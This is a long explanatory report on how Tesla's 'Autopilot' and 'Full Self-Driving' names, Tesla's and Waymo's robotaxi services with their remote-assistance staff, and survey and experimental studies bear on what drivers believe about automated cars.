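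The phrase "engineering reality" is therefore a DMV official's record of what Moore said, not something Moore wrote. Hawkins also thinks "tweet" was a mistake and referred to Musk's remarks on the January earnings call. But the rest of the memo makes the disagreement fairly clear. Tesla's staff said the software would need to go one or two million miles per driver interaction to reach a higher level of automation. They said that Musk was extrapolating from its rate of improvement, and that they couldn't say whether this rate would get them to Level 5 by the end of the year. Musk may well have believed his forecast. Investors and customers heard it directly from him, but his engineers' doubts became public only because PlainSite, a legal transparency group, filed a public records request.

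The forecasts began in 2013, according to Wikipedia's article *Tesla Autopilot*, and have continued since 2021. In October 2025 Musk told investors that millions of existing cars could become fully self-driving with "a simple software update", according to Teslarati's live notes of the call. On the same call Tesla confirmed that V14 Lite would come to Hardware 3 cars in 2026 (Tesla North, *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025), so not every car could get the same update. That month NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes.

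Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a report for investors published in July, presents a software release that lets owners view and share their "Self-Driving Stats" as "further promoting our autonomous capabilities". But a footnote to the product's name on the same page reads "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous".

### From "(Beta)" to "(Supervised)"

Tesla required supervision long before the word was in the name. In its 2021 release notes, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension*, Tesla told drivers to use the beta only if they paid "constant attention to the road". In 2024, it replaced "(Beta)" in the name with "(Supervised)". InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers* rightly called the old label more ambiguous. A driver could take "Beta" to mean only that the software was unfinished and might have small faults, whereas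 "Supervised" at least implies that someone must monitor the system.

Tesla was already using "(Supervised)" in its release notes by May 2024, though some accounts date this change to early 2026, when Tesla altered its marketing to satisfy California after a judge ruled that the name was false advertising. In 2026 Tesla made bigger changes to what customers could buy. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January. In February it stopped selling FSD outright for $8,000, leaving only the $99 monthly subscription.

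Electrek points out that ending outright sales also separated Tesla from its old promise that cars bought with FSD would one day drive unsupervised. The change also weakens the lawyers' reading of "capability" for new customers, because someone who pays $99 for a month is paying for what the car does that month, while someone who paid thousands of dollars in 2016 could sensibly have been paying for a future ability.

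While the label became more cautious, Tesla relaxed the way it checks on drivers. An older version of its manual told them to keep their hands on the wheel whenever FSD was on. In May 2024, version 12.4 began to use the cabin camera in place of some of the prompts to tug the wheel, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v12.4* (2024). This didn't necessarily make monitoring worse, because a camera has some chance of catching a driver who holds the wheel while looking at something else. A 2025 change is harder to defend on safety grounds, because it made the camera system less sensitive to brief glances away from the road. Tesla didn't mention it in the release notes. Elluswamy called the change "much needed", according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*.

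Tesla also uses "self-driving" for much simpler features. Its manual page *Autosteer*, which covers lane-keeping and automatic lane changes, directs owners to a "Self-Driving" menu to find out which "Self-Driving feature" their car has.

### The system in late 2026

The current American manual describes a system that drivers can use on any type of road and switch on at any speed below 85 miles per hour. The car pulls out from where it is parked, follows the route and looks for a parking space at the destination. The driver picks one of five speed profiles, from "Sloth", which stays under the speed limit, to "Mad Max". While the software is on, the word "Self-Driving" appears in blue on the screen.

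Tesla requires "a fully attentive driver" throughout and forbids handheld devices. In practice the software tolerates some inattention. A warning appears if the driver *repeatedly* looks away, and the manual gives no number of seconds. If the driver keeps ignoring warnings, the software shuts off for the rest of the trip, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". If the driver still doesn't take over, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. (In SAE's terms this stop is failure mitigation.)

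Tesla suspends a driver's access for a week after five strikeouts, but it removes a strikeout if the driver goes three and a half days without another. Under those rules, a driver could ignore all the warnings once every four days and never be suspended.

Fadilpasic (2026), in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, reported dozens of cases of drivers falling asleep in the United States and Canada. That is few compared with the number of users, though it includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported. The cases also do not show that the name was to blame, since people fall asleep in cars with no automation too.

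The number of FSD users has grown quickly. Electrek's *Tesla discloses ‘FSD subscriber’ count for the first time* put it at 1.1 million at the end of 2025, about 12 percent of all the cars Tesla had ever sold. Tesla calls these "active subscriptions", although 70 percent of the users had bought the software outright. The count reached 1.48 million in June 2026 and 1.74 million in September, according to 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%*, a Chinese newspaper report on Tesla's results. More than 75 percent of new Teslas delivered in North America in the third quarter came with FSD, up from a little over 55 percent the quarter before. In 2021 nearly everyone with the beta worked for Tesla and presumably knew its limits. Most North American buyers of new Teslas now get the software, and many of them will know little about it beyond its name and what the car shows on screen. Musk's full pay package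 depends partly on this growth, since its targets include ten million subscriptions, according to InsideEVs.

None of these customers can yet use their cars unsupervised. On the October 2026 earnings call, Elluswamy, now Tesla's head of AI, said this would become possible in the second quarter of 2027. As a first step, he said, owners would add their cars to the fleet of Tesla's taxi service. Lambert explained in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026) that an owner's car would then drive unsupervised only where that service already runs, in parts of a few cities and with Tesla managing the operation. If Tesla delivers it, that would be real automated driving in privately owned cars, but much less than what Lambert says Musk has been selling since 2016, a car whose owner can sleep in the back on the way to anywhere.

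### Tesla's defence of the name

In a lawsuit filed in February 2026 to overturn California's ruling, Tesla mainly argues that customers can't buy or use the features without being told repeatedly that the cars are not autonomous. It also argues that the DMV never produced evidence of real confusion among buyers, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Tesla does warn drivers, sometimes bluntly. The 2024 release notes copied in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2* include the instruction "Do not become complacent."

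Critics reply that the warnings have not worked on everyone. Electrek, which is openly hostile to Tesla's position, reports that a poll by Tesla's expert found that the names at least partly confused about a third of buyers. In the Florida case, Scott held that the dead driver's widow should be able to argue to a jury that the warnings in the manual and the click-through agreement were inadequate.

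Tesla's promotion also weakens the argument, because it tends to leave out what the warnings say about the driver. In March 2026 Tesla reposted a video of an 87-year-old woman trying FSD in a Cybertruck, with the message that the software "can give you back your freedom". Angel Reyes, an injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that technology that needs a capable supervisor should not be sold as a "magical mobility solution" to people who can't drive safely without it. Injury lawyers have an interest in making this objection, but it is sound, because a warning doesn't help a driver who reacts too slowly.

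Tesla also argues that the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. If so, the company may have a fair complaint about the regulator's delay, but the delay is irrelevant to what drivers understood the names to mean.

The comparison with aviation, where a pilot stays in charge while the autopilot is on, supports at most the name "Autopilot", and critics answer that pilots train for that role and most drivers don't. It doesn't support "Full Self-Driving", the name Tesla still uses, because no aircraft has a "full self-flying" mode that the crew must watch at every moment. It is also hard to argue that Tesla has no plainer name available, since Lambert reported the European name "Tesla Assisted Driving".

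The remaining argument is that the product is catching up with its name. The software has improved. In 2016 it could not respond to a traffic light, and in January 2026 MotorTrend called FSD the best driver-assistance system on the market. Version 15 reached early-access users in November 2026. One of them, Sawyer Merritt, said that in a parking lot the car braked for a person running across its path before he had seen them. Tesla claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions, the moments when a driver must step in to prevent something serious. But Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla doesn't say how far the previous version went between them.

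Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell how close the product is to full self-driving. If the previous version needed a critical intervention every 1,000 miles, version 15 would need one every 25,000 miles, which is one-fortieth of the lower figure that Tesla's staff gave the DMV in 2021. A driver commuting 10,000 miles a year would then have to make a critical intervention once every two and a half years on average, and would have to watch the road the whole time to be ready for it.

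## Robotaxis: cars with no one in the driver's seat

A private Tesla running FSD has a driver to catch the software's rare mistakes. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat does not, so its software must cope with the problem or stop the car. In 2025 and 2026, American companies used the word "robotaxi" for cars with no employee on board, cars with an employee in the front passenger seat, and cars with an employee at the wheel. Waymo carries the public with no employee on board, while Tesla has tried all three arrangements.

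### How a Waymo ride works

A passenger orders the car in Waymo's app, or through Uber in Austin and Atlanta, and it arrives empty. It can only go to places inside Waymo's service area, which varies widely in size between cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars and a service area of over 330 square miles in San Francisco in September 2026, compared with about 100 cars and 50 square miles in Dallas. In late October, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles across five markets, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

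Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that these are Level 4 trips. Peña (2026), *Written Testimony*, explains that Waymo uses twelve methods, including simulation and closed-course tests, to judge whether its software is ready for "a specific Operational Design Domain". A board of three executives then makes the decision. Waymo does not update its software or expand its service area without this review. The testimony does not list the weather or road types that Waymo's cars avoid, and a passenger couldn't work them out from the words "fully autonomous".

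In California the state must agree to the limits too. According to San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, the DMV permits driving without a safety driver only in a designated area and under conditions that the operator identifies. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) must issue a second permit before the operator can carry passengers. In August 2026 the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California down to the Mexican border (Maxwell 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). Waymo said it would open these areas gradually, so rides may not yet be available everywhere its cars can legally carry passengers.

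Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes what happens when the software can't interpret a situation with confidence. For example, if a car reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an odd pattern, the software can send a remote agent a question about which lane they close. The agent looks through the car's outside cameras, studies a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the footage. Meanwhile the software keeps driving, and it usually resolves the question before the agent answers.

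The agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The software checks the proposal against what is around the car and may delay or refuse it. In one of Waymo's videos, the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter the proposed path. If the software finds no safe way forward, the car stops. It may set off again later, or Waymo's roadside staff may have to come and drive it away.

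### What remote staff can and cannot do

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give advice. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) adds that a truck whose request goes unanswered should still be able to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is a good test of remote *assistance*, which may get the vehicle moving again but shouldn't be needed to keep it safe.

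Waymo gave a similar account. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars and did not watch them continuously. About half worked in the Philippines and held Philippine driving licences, and the rest worked in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo's letter to Markey lists routine tasks such as checking whether a car is clean. Only a specialist team in the United States deals with crashes, police and towing.

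That team also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped on a fast road, an agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour with the wheels at a fixed angle. Waymo said nobody had used it outside training.

All seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff step in, according to the Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's other figures limit how much time its staff could spend helping. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, an average of about 106 seconds for each of 400,000 weekly rides, even if no agent is ever idle. So people in the Philippines can't be secretly driving the cars from start to finish. But even a few seconds of advice can matter a great deal if it comes at the wrong moment.

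The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Markey's office took this as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their software would reject dangerous advice. It is only one case, but it contradicts the strongest version of that assurance, that the software would always reject such advice.

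In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the engineer Philip Koopman argues that a Waymo arguably drops to Level 2 for tens of seconds while it asks a remote agent for help. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares the agents to air traffic controllers, since they clarify a situation without steering. That comparison fits Waymo's design better, because a Level 2 driver must watch the road throughout and a Waymo agent looks only when asked. Waymo (2025) also published the results of an outside audit of its remote programme, in which the auditor checked that the work was not remote driving. Koopman's objection still has some force, because a Level 4 system is supposed to detect and respond to everything on the road by itself. If the software accepts an agent's mistaken account of a school bus, the agent has done part of that detecting.

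### Waymo gives up "self-driving"

Waymo used to call its own cars "self-driving", and Waymo (2017) looked forward to "a fully self-driving fleet". In January 2021 it switched to "fully autonomous", saying that other companies were misusing the old term. KVIA's *Self-driving pioneer Waymo dumps the term ‘self-driving’* noted that Waymo named no carmaker, but Tesla had put its "Full Self-Driving" beta on city streets less than three months before. Waymo also renamed its public education campaign "Let's Talk Autonomous Driving".

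Waymo had another argument, which got less attention. CDLLife's *Waymo drops term “self-driving” from autonomous driving technology* quotes the company as saying, "Waymo's vehicles don't drive themselves." Waymo said it was automating the task of driving, so "autonomous driving" was more accurate. The distinction fits the company's habit of calling its software "the Waymo Driver", though it sounds like hair-splitting. Waymo's argument treats its system, rather than the car, as the driver. That puts the responsibility in a sensible place, but "autonomous" hardly conveys this to someone who hasn't read the explanation.

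The term "self-driving" has remained in use anyway. Aurora still describes its trucks as "self-driving technology". When Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa in October 2026, its announcement (Waymo, 2026) quoted the head of a San Diego seniors' charity on "self-driving technology like Waymo's". *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), the Senate Commerce Committee hearing where Peña testified beside a Tesla executive, was subtitled "The Future of Self-Driving Cars".

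### Tesla's Robotaxi service

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, a limited group of passengers and an employee in each car as a safety monitor. Texas imposed little regulation, according to EVXL's *Tesla Faces Regulatory Delays for Robotaxi Launch in California* (2025). Tesla later told Markey that it had run "a fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025, which may describe what the software was designed to do but omits the employee in each car.

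California was stricter, and Tesla's service there fit the name "robotaxi" less well. In July 2025 Tesla announced robotaxis across the Bay Area. San Jose Inside reported in *Tesla’s Bay Area Employees-only ‘Robotaxi’ Rollout in Bay Area Has Human Driver* that the CPUC responded that Tesla had no approval for autonomous passenger service "with or without a driver" and hadn't applied for any. Musk had said Tesla was getting "regulatory permission", according to techyes.

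Tesla did have two permits, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*. A charter-service permit let it carry people in a *non-autonomous* car with a driver, and a DMV permit dating from 2014 let it test autonomous cars with a safety driver. The result was a chauffeur service whose drivers used FSD, and Tesla described it that way in its disclosures to customers, according to Aaj English's *Tesla touts California robotaxis but does nothing to get permits*. Customers who saw the name "Robotaxi" but didn't read the disclosures might have been surprised to find someone at the wheel.

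Electrek (2026) found that Tesla did not have to file the reports that the CPUC requires of Waymo, because the Bay Area cars legally counted as ordinary driven cars. Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* reports that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles under its California testing permit for six years in a row, while Waymo logged more than 13 million as it obtained a full set of approvals. On 23 October 2026, the California DMV (2026) still listed Tesla Robotaxi LLC among the companies allowed to test with a driver.

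Tesla gradually removed employees from its robotaxis in Austin. Musk announced their removal in January 2026, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). That spring most of the cars still had an employee in the front passenger seat, techyes reported. In June Tesla announced "unsupervised" robotaxis across the Austin area, according to RTTNews' *Tesla Launches Robotaxi Service In Austin*. Outsiders didn't see signs that the whole Austin fleet was running without employees on board until August, and Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, presented this only as a possibility.

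Tesla's remote staff, who work in Austin and Palo Alto, can do more than Waymo's. They can advise the car, change its path and nudge it forwards or backwards. Tesla told Markey in a letter that, as a last resort, they can also take direct control of a car that has stopped or almost stopped, and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Under SAE's definitions, that is remote driving. Tesla says this happens rarely and saves waiting for someone to come and move the car. Both claims are plausible, but Tesla gave Markey no figures on how often it happens.

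By late 2026 Tesla's service was real and growing fast. On 3 September Tesla announced one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December it announced ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, pointed out that this total might include supervised miles, but it could also be entirely unsupervised. If the roughly 1,300 cars counted by an independent tracker had all been running since September, each would have had to cover 77 miles a day, well under half of what Waymo's cars averaged in February.

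Some of these cars are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, which Tesla was running in Austin and Dallas and planned to bring to Miami on 10 December. Nevada has authorised Tesla to run up to 5,000 "fully autonomous" taxis in the county that includes Las Vegas, and Waymo up to 1,000, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Tesla's cars drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, but Waymo's were driving seven times as many miles as Tesla's nationally, according to Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026).

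### One trip and the people behind it

Suppose that in late 2026 a woman in Austin takes a Waymo to dinner and a Tesla Robotaxi home. On each trip, the car encounters a confusing set of traffic cones, then gets stuck, and finally another driver hits it.

| | Waymo | Tesla Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Before she gets in | Mechanics, cleaners, electricians, depot guards and managers; the professional drivers who helped validate the software | Operations staff and their supervisors; people to clean, charge and repair the car |
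| In the car | Only her | Only her; a year earlier, a Tesla employee too |
| She asks for help | A support agent | A remote operator, who talks to her over the car's audio |
| The cones | A remote agent in Arizona, Michigan or the Philippines | A remote operator in Austin or Palo Alto |
| The car gets stuck | A remote agent, then roadside staff who drive it away | A remote operator, who may drive it slowly; otherwise field staff or a first responder |
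| The crash | The US response team, police and perhaps a tow-truck driver | Remote and field staff, police and perhaps a tow-truck driver |

She would probably have met none of these people if nothing had gone wrong, but in Tesla's Bay Area service, one of them would have been driving the car.

Sometimes the person who helps doesn't work for either company. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer at the scene of a shooting in early 2026 had to get into a stopped Waymo and drive it out of the way. Waymo had people who could advise the car or fetch it, but the officer was the person closest to it.

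### From the taxi to the private car

It is plausible that people who get used to riding in robotaxis might come to expect too much of the cars they own. Waymo's 2021 warning about the word "self-driving" is not evidence for this, because it included no data and was not about the effect of taxi rides.

The risk is probably smaller with Waymo than with Tesla, because Waymo runs its own fleet and passengers can't use the same system in their own cars. Tesla's taxis include ordinary-looking Model Ys, and their software is built on FSD. A passenger could ride across Austin in a Model Y with nobody in front, then get into her own Model Y, see "Self-Driving" on the screen and wonder why she has to watch the road.

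Her question has good answers. The taxi stays in an area Tesla has chosen, with remote staff on call, while her own car will try almost any road. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, reported a passenger's account of a ten-minute trip that took 70 minutes because the taxi could not use highways. Private owners regularly use FSD on highways, under supervision, so she could not judge her own car's highway driving from the taxi's record.

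Waymo's safety record doesn't transfer to people's own cars either. Waymo told Markey that its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. This evidence is measured, but it concerns Waymo's software and sensors in Waymo's service areas. Ride counts are also measured, but they show how many people have been exposed to driverless cars, not what those people concluded about their own cars.

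Expectations could also shift in the opposite direction, though this too is conjecture. Markey's office argued that calling a product that needs constant supervision "Full Self-Driving" gives the public reason to doubt that Tesla's robotaxis are truly autonomous. Some owners might also learn the difference from a taxi ride, if they notice that the taxi never tells anyone to pay attention.

To test whether riding in robotaxis makes Tesla owners less attentive in their own cars, a study could record how often the same owners look away from the road before and after their first driverless rides, and compare them with similar owners who had not yet taken one. Comparing only owners who take robotaxis with those who don't would be less reliable, because enthusiasts may be more likely both to try the taxi and to trust their own cars. The answer would matter more under Tesla's plan to let owners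 add their cars to its taxi fleet, since the same car could then need a driver's full attention on one street and no driver on the next.

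## Surveys and experiments on what names lead drivers to believe

How robotaxi rides affect what people expect of their own cars is still guesswork. Names are easier to study, because a researcher can read one out to a stranger and ask what the car will do. The usual worry about a name like "Autopilot" consists of three claims:

1. The name raises expectations. A driver who hears "Autopilot" assumes, for example, that the car will avoid a van moving over from the next lane.
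2. The expectations produce overtrust. The driver counts on the car to do this although it can't.
3. The overtrust changes behaviour. The driver reads a message on her phone, and nobody is watching when the van moves over.

Each claim could be true even if the next were false. A driver's high opinion of a system might be accurate, and a driver who greatly overestimates a system might still watch the road, out of habit or because a camera monitors her.

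Liza Dixon, a human-machine interaction researcher in Germany, made the best-known version of the argument in *Autonowashing* (2020). She coined the title word, modelled on "greenwashing", for the gap between how automation is presented and what it can do. She argued that descriptions in marketing and the media affect what people think a system can do, and then how they use it. As she explained in TNW's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in 'self-driving' cars* (2020), trust goes wrong when drivers don't understand their car but think they do.

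Autonowashing covers more than product names. TNW's examples include a 2016 Mercedes advertisement that asked whether the world was ready for "a vehicle that can drive itself". Mercedes withdrew it after complaints. The car was an E-Class, a name that does not refer to automation, so a better name would not have prevented the problem. Dixon's paper offers case studies and discussion, so the evidence for each claim has to come from surveys and experiments.

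### What drivers infer from a name alone

The best evidence that names raise expectations is a telephone survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports the survey, which interviewed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 US drivers in 2018. Each driver heard two names, picked at random from those of five Level 2 systems then on sale: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. The interviewers didn't mention the car brands or describe the systems, and asked only whether it would be safe to do certain things while the system was on.

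IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48 percent of people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or less for each of the other four names. Substantially more people also thought they could safely text, talk on a cellphone, read a book or look at the scenery with Autopilot than with the other systems. Six percent thought a nap would be fine with Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the others. Autopilot had the highest percentage for every behaviour measured, and the other four names differed much less from one another.

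About 800 people answered questions about each name, and each person heard randomly chosen names. The 15-point gap on hands-free driving is therefore very unlikely to come from differences between the people who heard each name. The napping figures are weaker evidence, because 6 percent of 800 is about 48 people, and the answers for the other names suggest that half of them might have approved of a nap whatever the system was called.

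Teoh's survey left out the brands, but "Autopilot" was already famous in 2018, and some respondents must have known it was Tesla's. Teoh therefore probably measured the combined effect of the name and Tesla's reputation. A carmaker's reputation can matter a good deal. Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023), in *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, asked 206 Japanese drivers to imagine Level 5 cars from nine carmakers, and found that people who trusted a carmaker also tended to trust its imaginary system. The influence of reputation hardly matters for deciding whether Tesla should keep the name, since drivers encounter the name and the reputation together. It matters more for predicting the effect of a new name, because Tesla's reputation would remain.

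Names can also make a system sound less capable than it is. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, yet at most a third of the people asked about it said this would be safe. Few of Teoh's respondents had driven a car with such a system, so he was measuring first impressions, which a manual or a salesperson might later correct. He acknowledges that a name alone can't teach anyone to use a system.

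Plainer words have problems too. *What's in a Name* (2017), an earlier online survey by Hillary Abraham and colleagues, found that people associated "Cruise" with lower levels of automation. "Assist" seemed to leave them unsure whether the system was assisting the driver or the reverse. IIHS says that even "automation", the word SAE prefers, "tends to evoke expectations that the vehicle can drive itself".

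A survey therefore needs to compare several names. The American motoring organisation AAA ran an often-quoted poll in October 2018 without such a comparison. In AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018), 40 percent of Americans expected systems "with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist" to be able to drive the car by themselves. AAA blamed the names in its headline. But it gave one figure for all three names combined and none for a plainer name, so perhaps 40 percent of Americans would have expected the same of any system that steers.

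Another survey makes that more plausible. Researchers at MIT and the market research firm J.D. Power gave 4,000 car owners a multiple-choice quiz, and most thought that driver-assistance technology was enough to make a car a "fully automated self driving vehicle", according to Streetsblog's *Study* (2021). People who believe this can expect too much of a car even without a misleading name.

### "Full Self-Driving" with and without "(Supervised)"

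Teoh's survey did not include "Full Self-Driving", but a newer British survey included it both with and without "(Supervised)" added. *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reported the results for the Department for Transport. The polling company Ipsos questioned 2,186 people aged 16 to 75 in March 2025, using an online panel weighted to match the UK population.

People were asked how much attention the person in the driver's seat must pay and who is legally responsible. Among the driver-assistance brands, they most often gave wrong answers about "Full Self-Driving", "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" and "Autopilot". For "BlueCruise" (Ford's system) and "SuperCruise", more people answered "don't know" instead. That may be safer, since a driver who knows she is unsure has a reason to look up the answer.

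Most people correctly said that the person in the driver's seat may not sleep, drink alcohol, hold a phone or watch television while any of the Tesla systems is on. They were most often wrong or unsure about "Full Self-Driving". Answers about whether drivers may take their hands off the wheel were worst for "Autopilot", which fits Teoh's result from seven years earlier.

Adding "(Supervised)" reduced the number of wrong answers about specific activities but made little difference to what people said about attention or legal responsibility. This is odd, because "supervised" is a word about attention. The reason may be that the label doesn't specify who supervises. Someone could take it as a sign that the car has limits, and rule out a nap, without realising that the person in the driver's seat is the supervisor. Ipsos did not test this explanation. It also did not observe anyone driving, so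 the survey doesn't show whether the extra word makes Tesla owners more attentive.

The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report surveyed more than 8,000 American consumers in 2025, and 48 percent said "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) technology should be illegal. The same survey, described in CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Is Deeply Unpopular, Survey Shows*, found that 78 percent wanted rules requiring Tesla's advertisements to show the proper use of Autopilot and FSD. Respondents had first read a description of what FSD does and how drivers are expected to use it, so their answers measure disapproval of the product rather than what they would have guessed from its name. Most of them will also never use FSD, and overtrust is dangerous mainly in people who do.

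### One car under two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, followed drivers from a first description of a system to a real road. They recruited 90 people around Washington, DC, who had never driven a car with a Level 2 system. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" and half about "DriveAssist". The researchers had invented both names for the same system, Super Cruise, in the same 2018 Cadillac with its logos covered.

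Participants got a booklet, a video or a live demonstration and filled in a questionnaire. They then drove about 31 miles on a quiet Maryland freeway with a researcher in the passenger seat, and afterwards answered many of the same questions. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity founded by AAA, sponsored the work.

Before the drive, all but two of the 90 participants correctly said that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to act at all times. The questionnaire also described eight situations that might end in a collision, such as a deer walking towards the lane. In all eight, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid the collision by itself, though in most it probably wouldn't have. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat, hold a phone conversation or drive faster than usual with the system on.

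| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew before the drive that the system needs visible lane lines | 96% | 76% |
| Knew after the drive that it doesn't respond to vehicles at the sides | 84% | 44% |
| Knew after the drive that it doesn't respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
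| Took more than five seconds to retake the wheel | 6% | 23% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

The figures for hands and feet do not necessarily show misuse. Super Cruise is a hands-free system, so drivers who took their hands off the wheel were using it as General Motors intended. More time with hands off the wheel shows confidence in the system, which may or may not be overtrust. How long drivers looked away from the road would have been a better sign of misuse, but the researchers did not report it.

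The reaction times come closer to measuring danger. Near the halfway point, the car stopped steering without advance notice, beeped and flashed a red light on the wheel. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to grip the wheel, and the slowest took 12 seconds. The researchers had set four seconds as the limit for an appropriate response, and on that measure the two groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount (*p* = 0.22).

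The five-second figures look more alarming, since a car travelling at 60 miles per hour covers 440 feet in that time, but they represent roughly eight drivers in one group and two in the other. Some drivers may also have been waiting for an instruction from the researcher, who sometimes told people to take the wheel. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet of the same name (2020) lists the figures among its key findings.

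Driving the car did not correct the mistaken beliefs. Afterwards the groups differed significantly on only three of the eight collision situations, because the DriveAssist group had become more confident while the AutonoDrive group had hardly changed. Before the drive, 27 percent of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve if its speed was set too high; afterwards, 62 percent did. They formed a good impression of the system and had few chances to see it fail, because they drove it for only half an hour on an easy road in dry daylight.

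The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the names, because the researchers also changed the training materials. In the DriveAssist video, the woman at the wheel rests her hands in her lap and a narrator explains the system in a neutral voice. In the AutonoDrive video, she puts her hands behind her head, smiles, and opens a water bottle with both hands. The narrator is enthusiastic about what the system can do and reads out its limits quickly in a flat tone. In the live version, the demonstrator personally vouched for AutonoDrive's reliability. Viewers might well have been overconfident after this training even if the system had been called DriveAssist.

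Singer and Jenness acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the name from that of the rest of the materials. In the journal version, *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, Singer, Tefft and colleagues (2024) attributed the overconfidence to training that stressed the system's capabilities and played down its limits. The results are still good evidence for Dixon's broader argument about marketing, because buyers normally see a name together with pictures and a sales pitch, and the AutonoDrive materials misled people without making any false statements.

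Singer and Jenness also suggest that a misleading name may influence even people who recognise that it is misleading. They point out that 42 percent of the AutonoDrive group said the name oversold the system, yet the group as a whole still overestimated it. This is possible, but the people who said the name oversold the system may not have been the ones who overestimated it.

A more recent German experiment has the same weakness. It tested whether better names help people understand their role. In *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) showed videos of dashboard displays for seven systems to 37 employees of BASt, the highway research institute that developed one of the schemes behind the SAE levels. One group saw descriptive names such as "Assisted Mode", "Automated Mode" and "Autonomous Mode". The other saw the same systems under names that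 sounded more like marketing: "Premium Cruise", "Ultimate Pilot" and "AI Drive".

The group shown descriptive names answered 73 percent of the questions about their own role correctly, compared with 50 percent for the other group. But their displays also included reminders such as "Please supervise and correct", and more than half of the group said they had relied on these. Both groups had first read BASt's explanation of assisted, automated and autonomous driving, so the descriptive names used words that group had just learned.

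In a task that depended more directly on the names, Czupi and Shi asked everyone to rank them from least to most automated. Six of the 19 people with descriptive names got the order right, and none of the 18 with marketing-style names did. This suggests that descriptive names can help, but they may achieve little alone, since the other 13 people with descriptive names got the order wrong soon after a lesson in the vocabulary.

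### Owners who say they understand

Tesla has its own evidence that owners are not misled. In October 2016, Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, asked the company to stop advertising an "Autopilot" function. Tesla had a market research firm, puls Marktforschung, ask 675 Tesla owners in Germany seven questions. According to Korosec's *Tesla to Germany* (2016), 98 percent said they understood that a driver using Autopilot must keep control of the car at all times.

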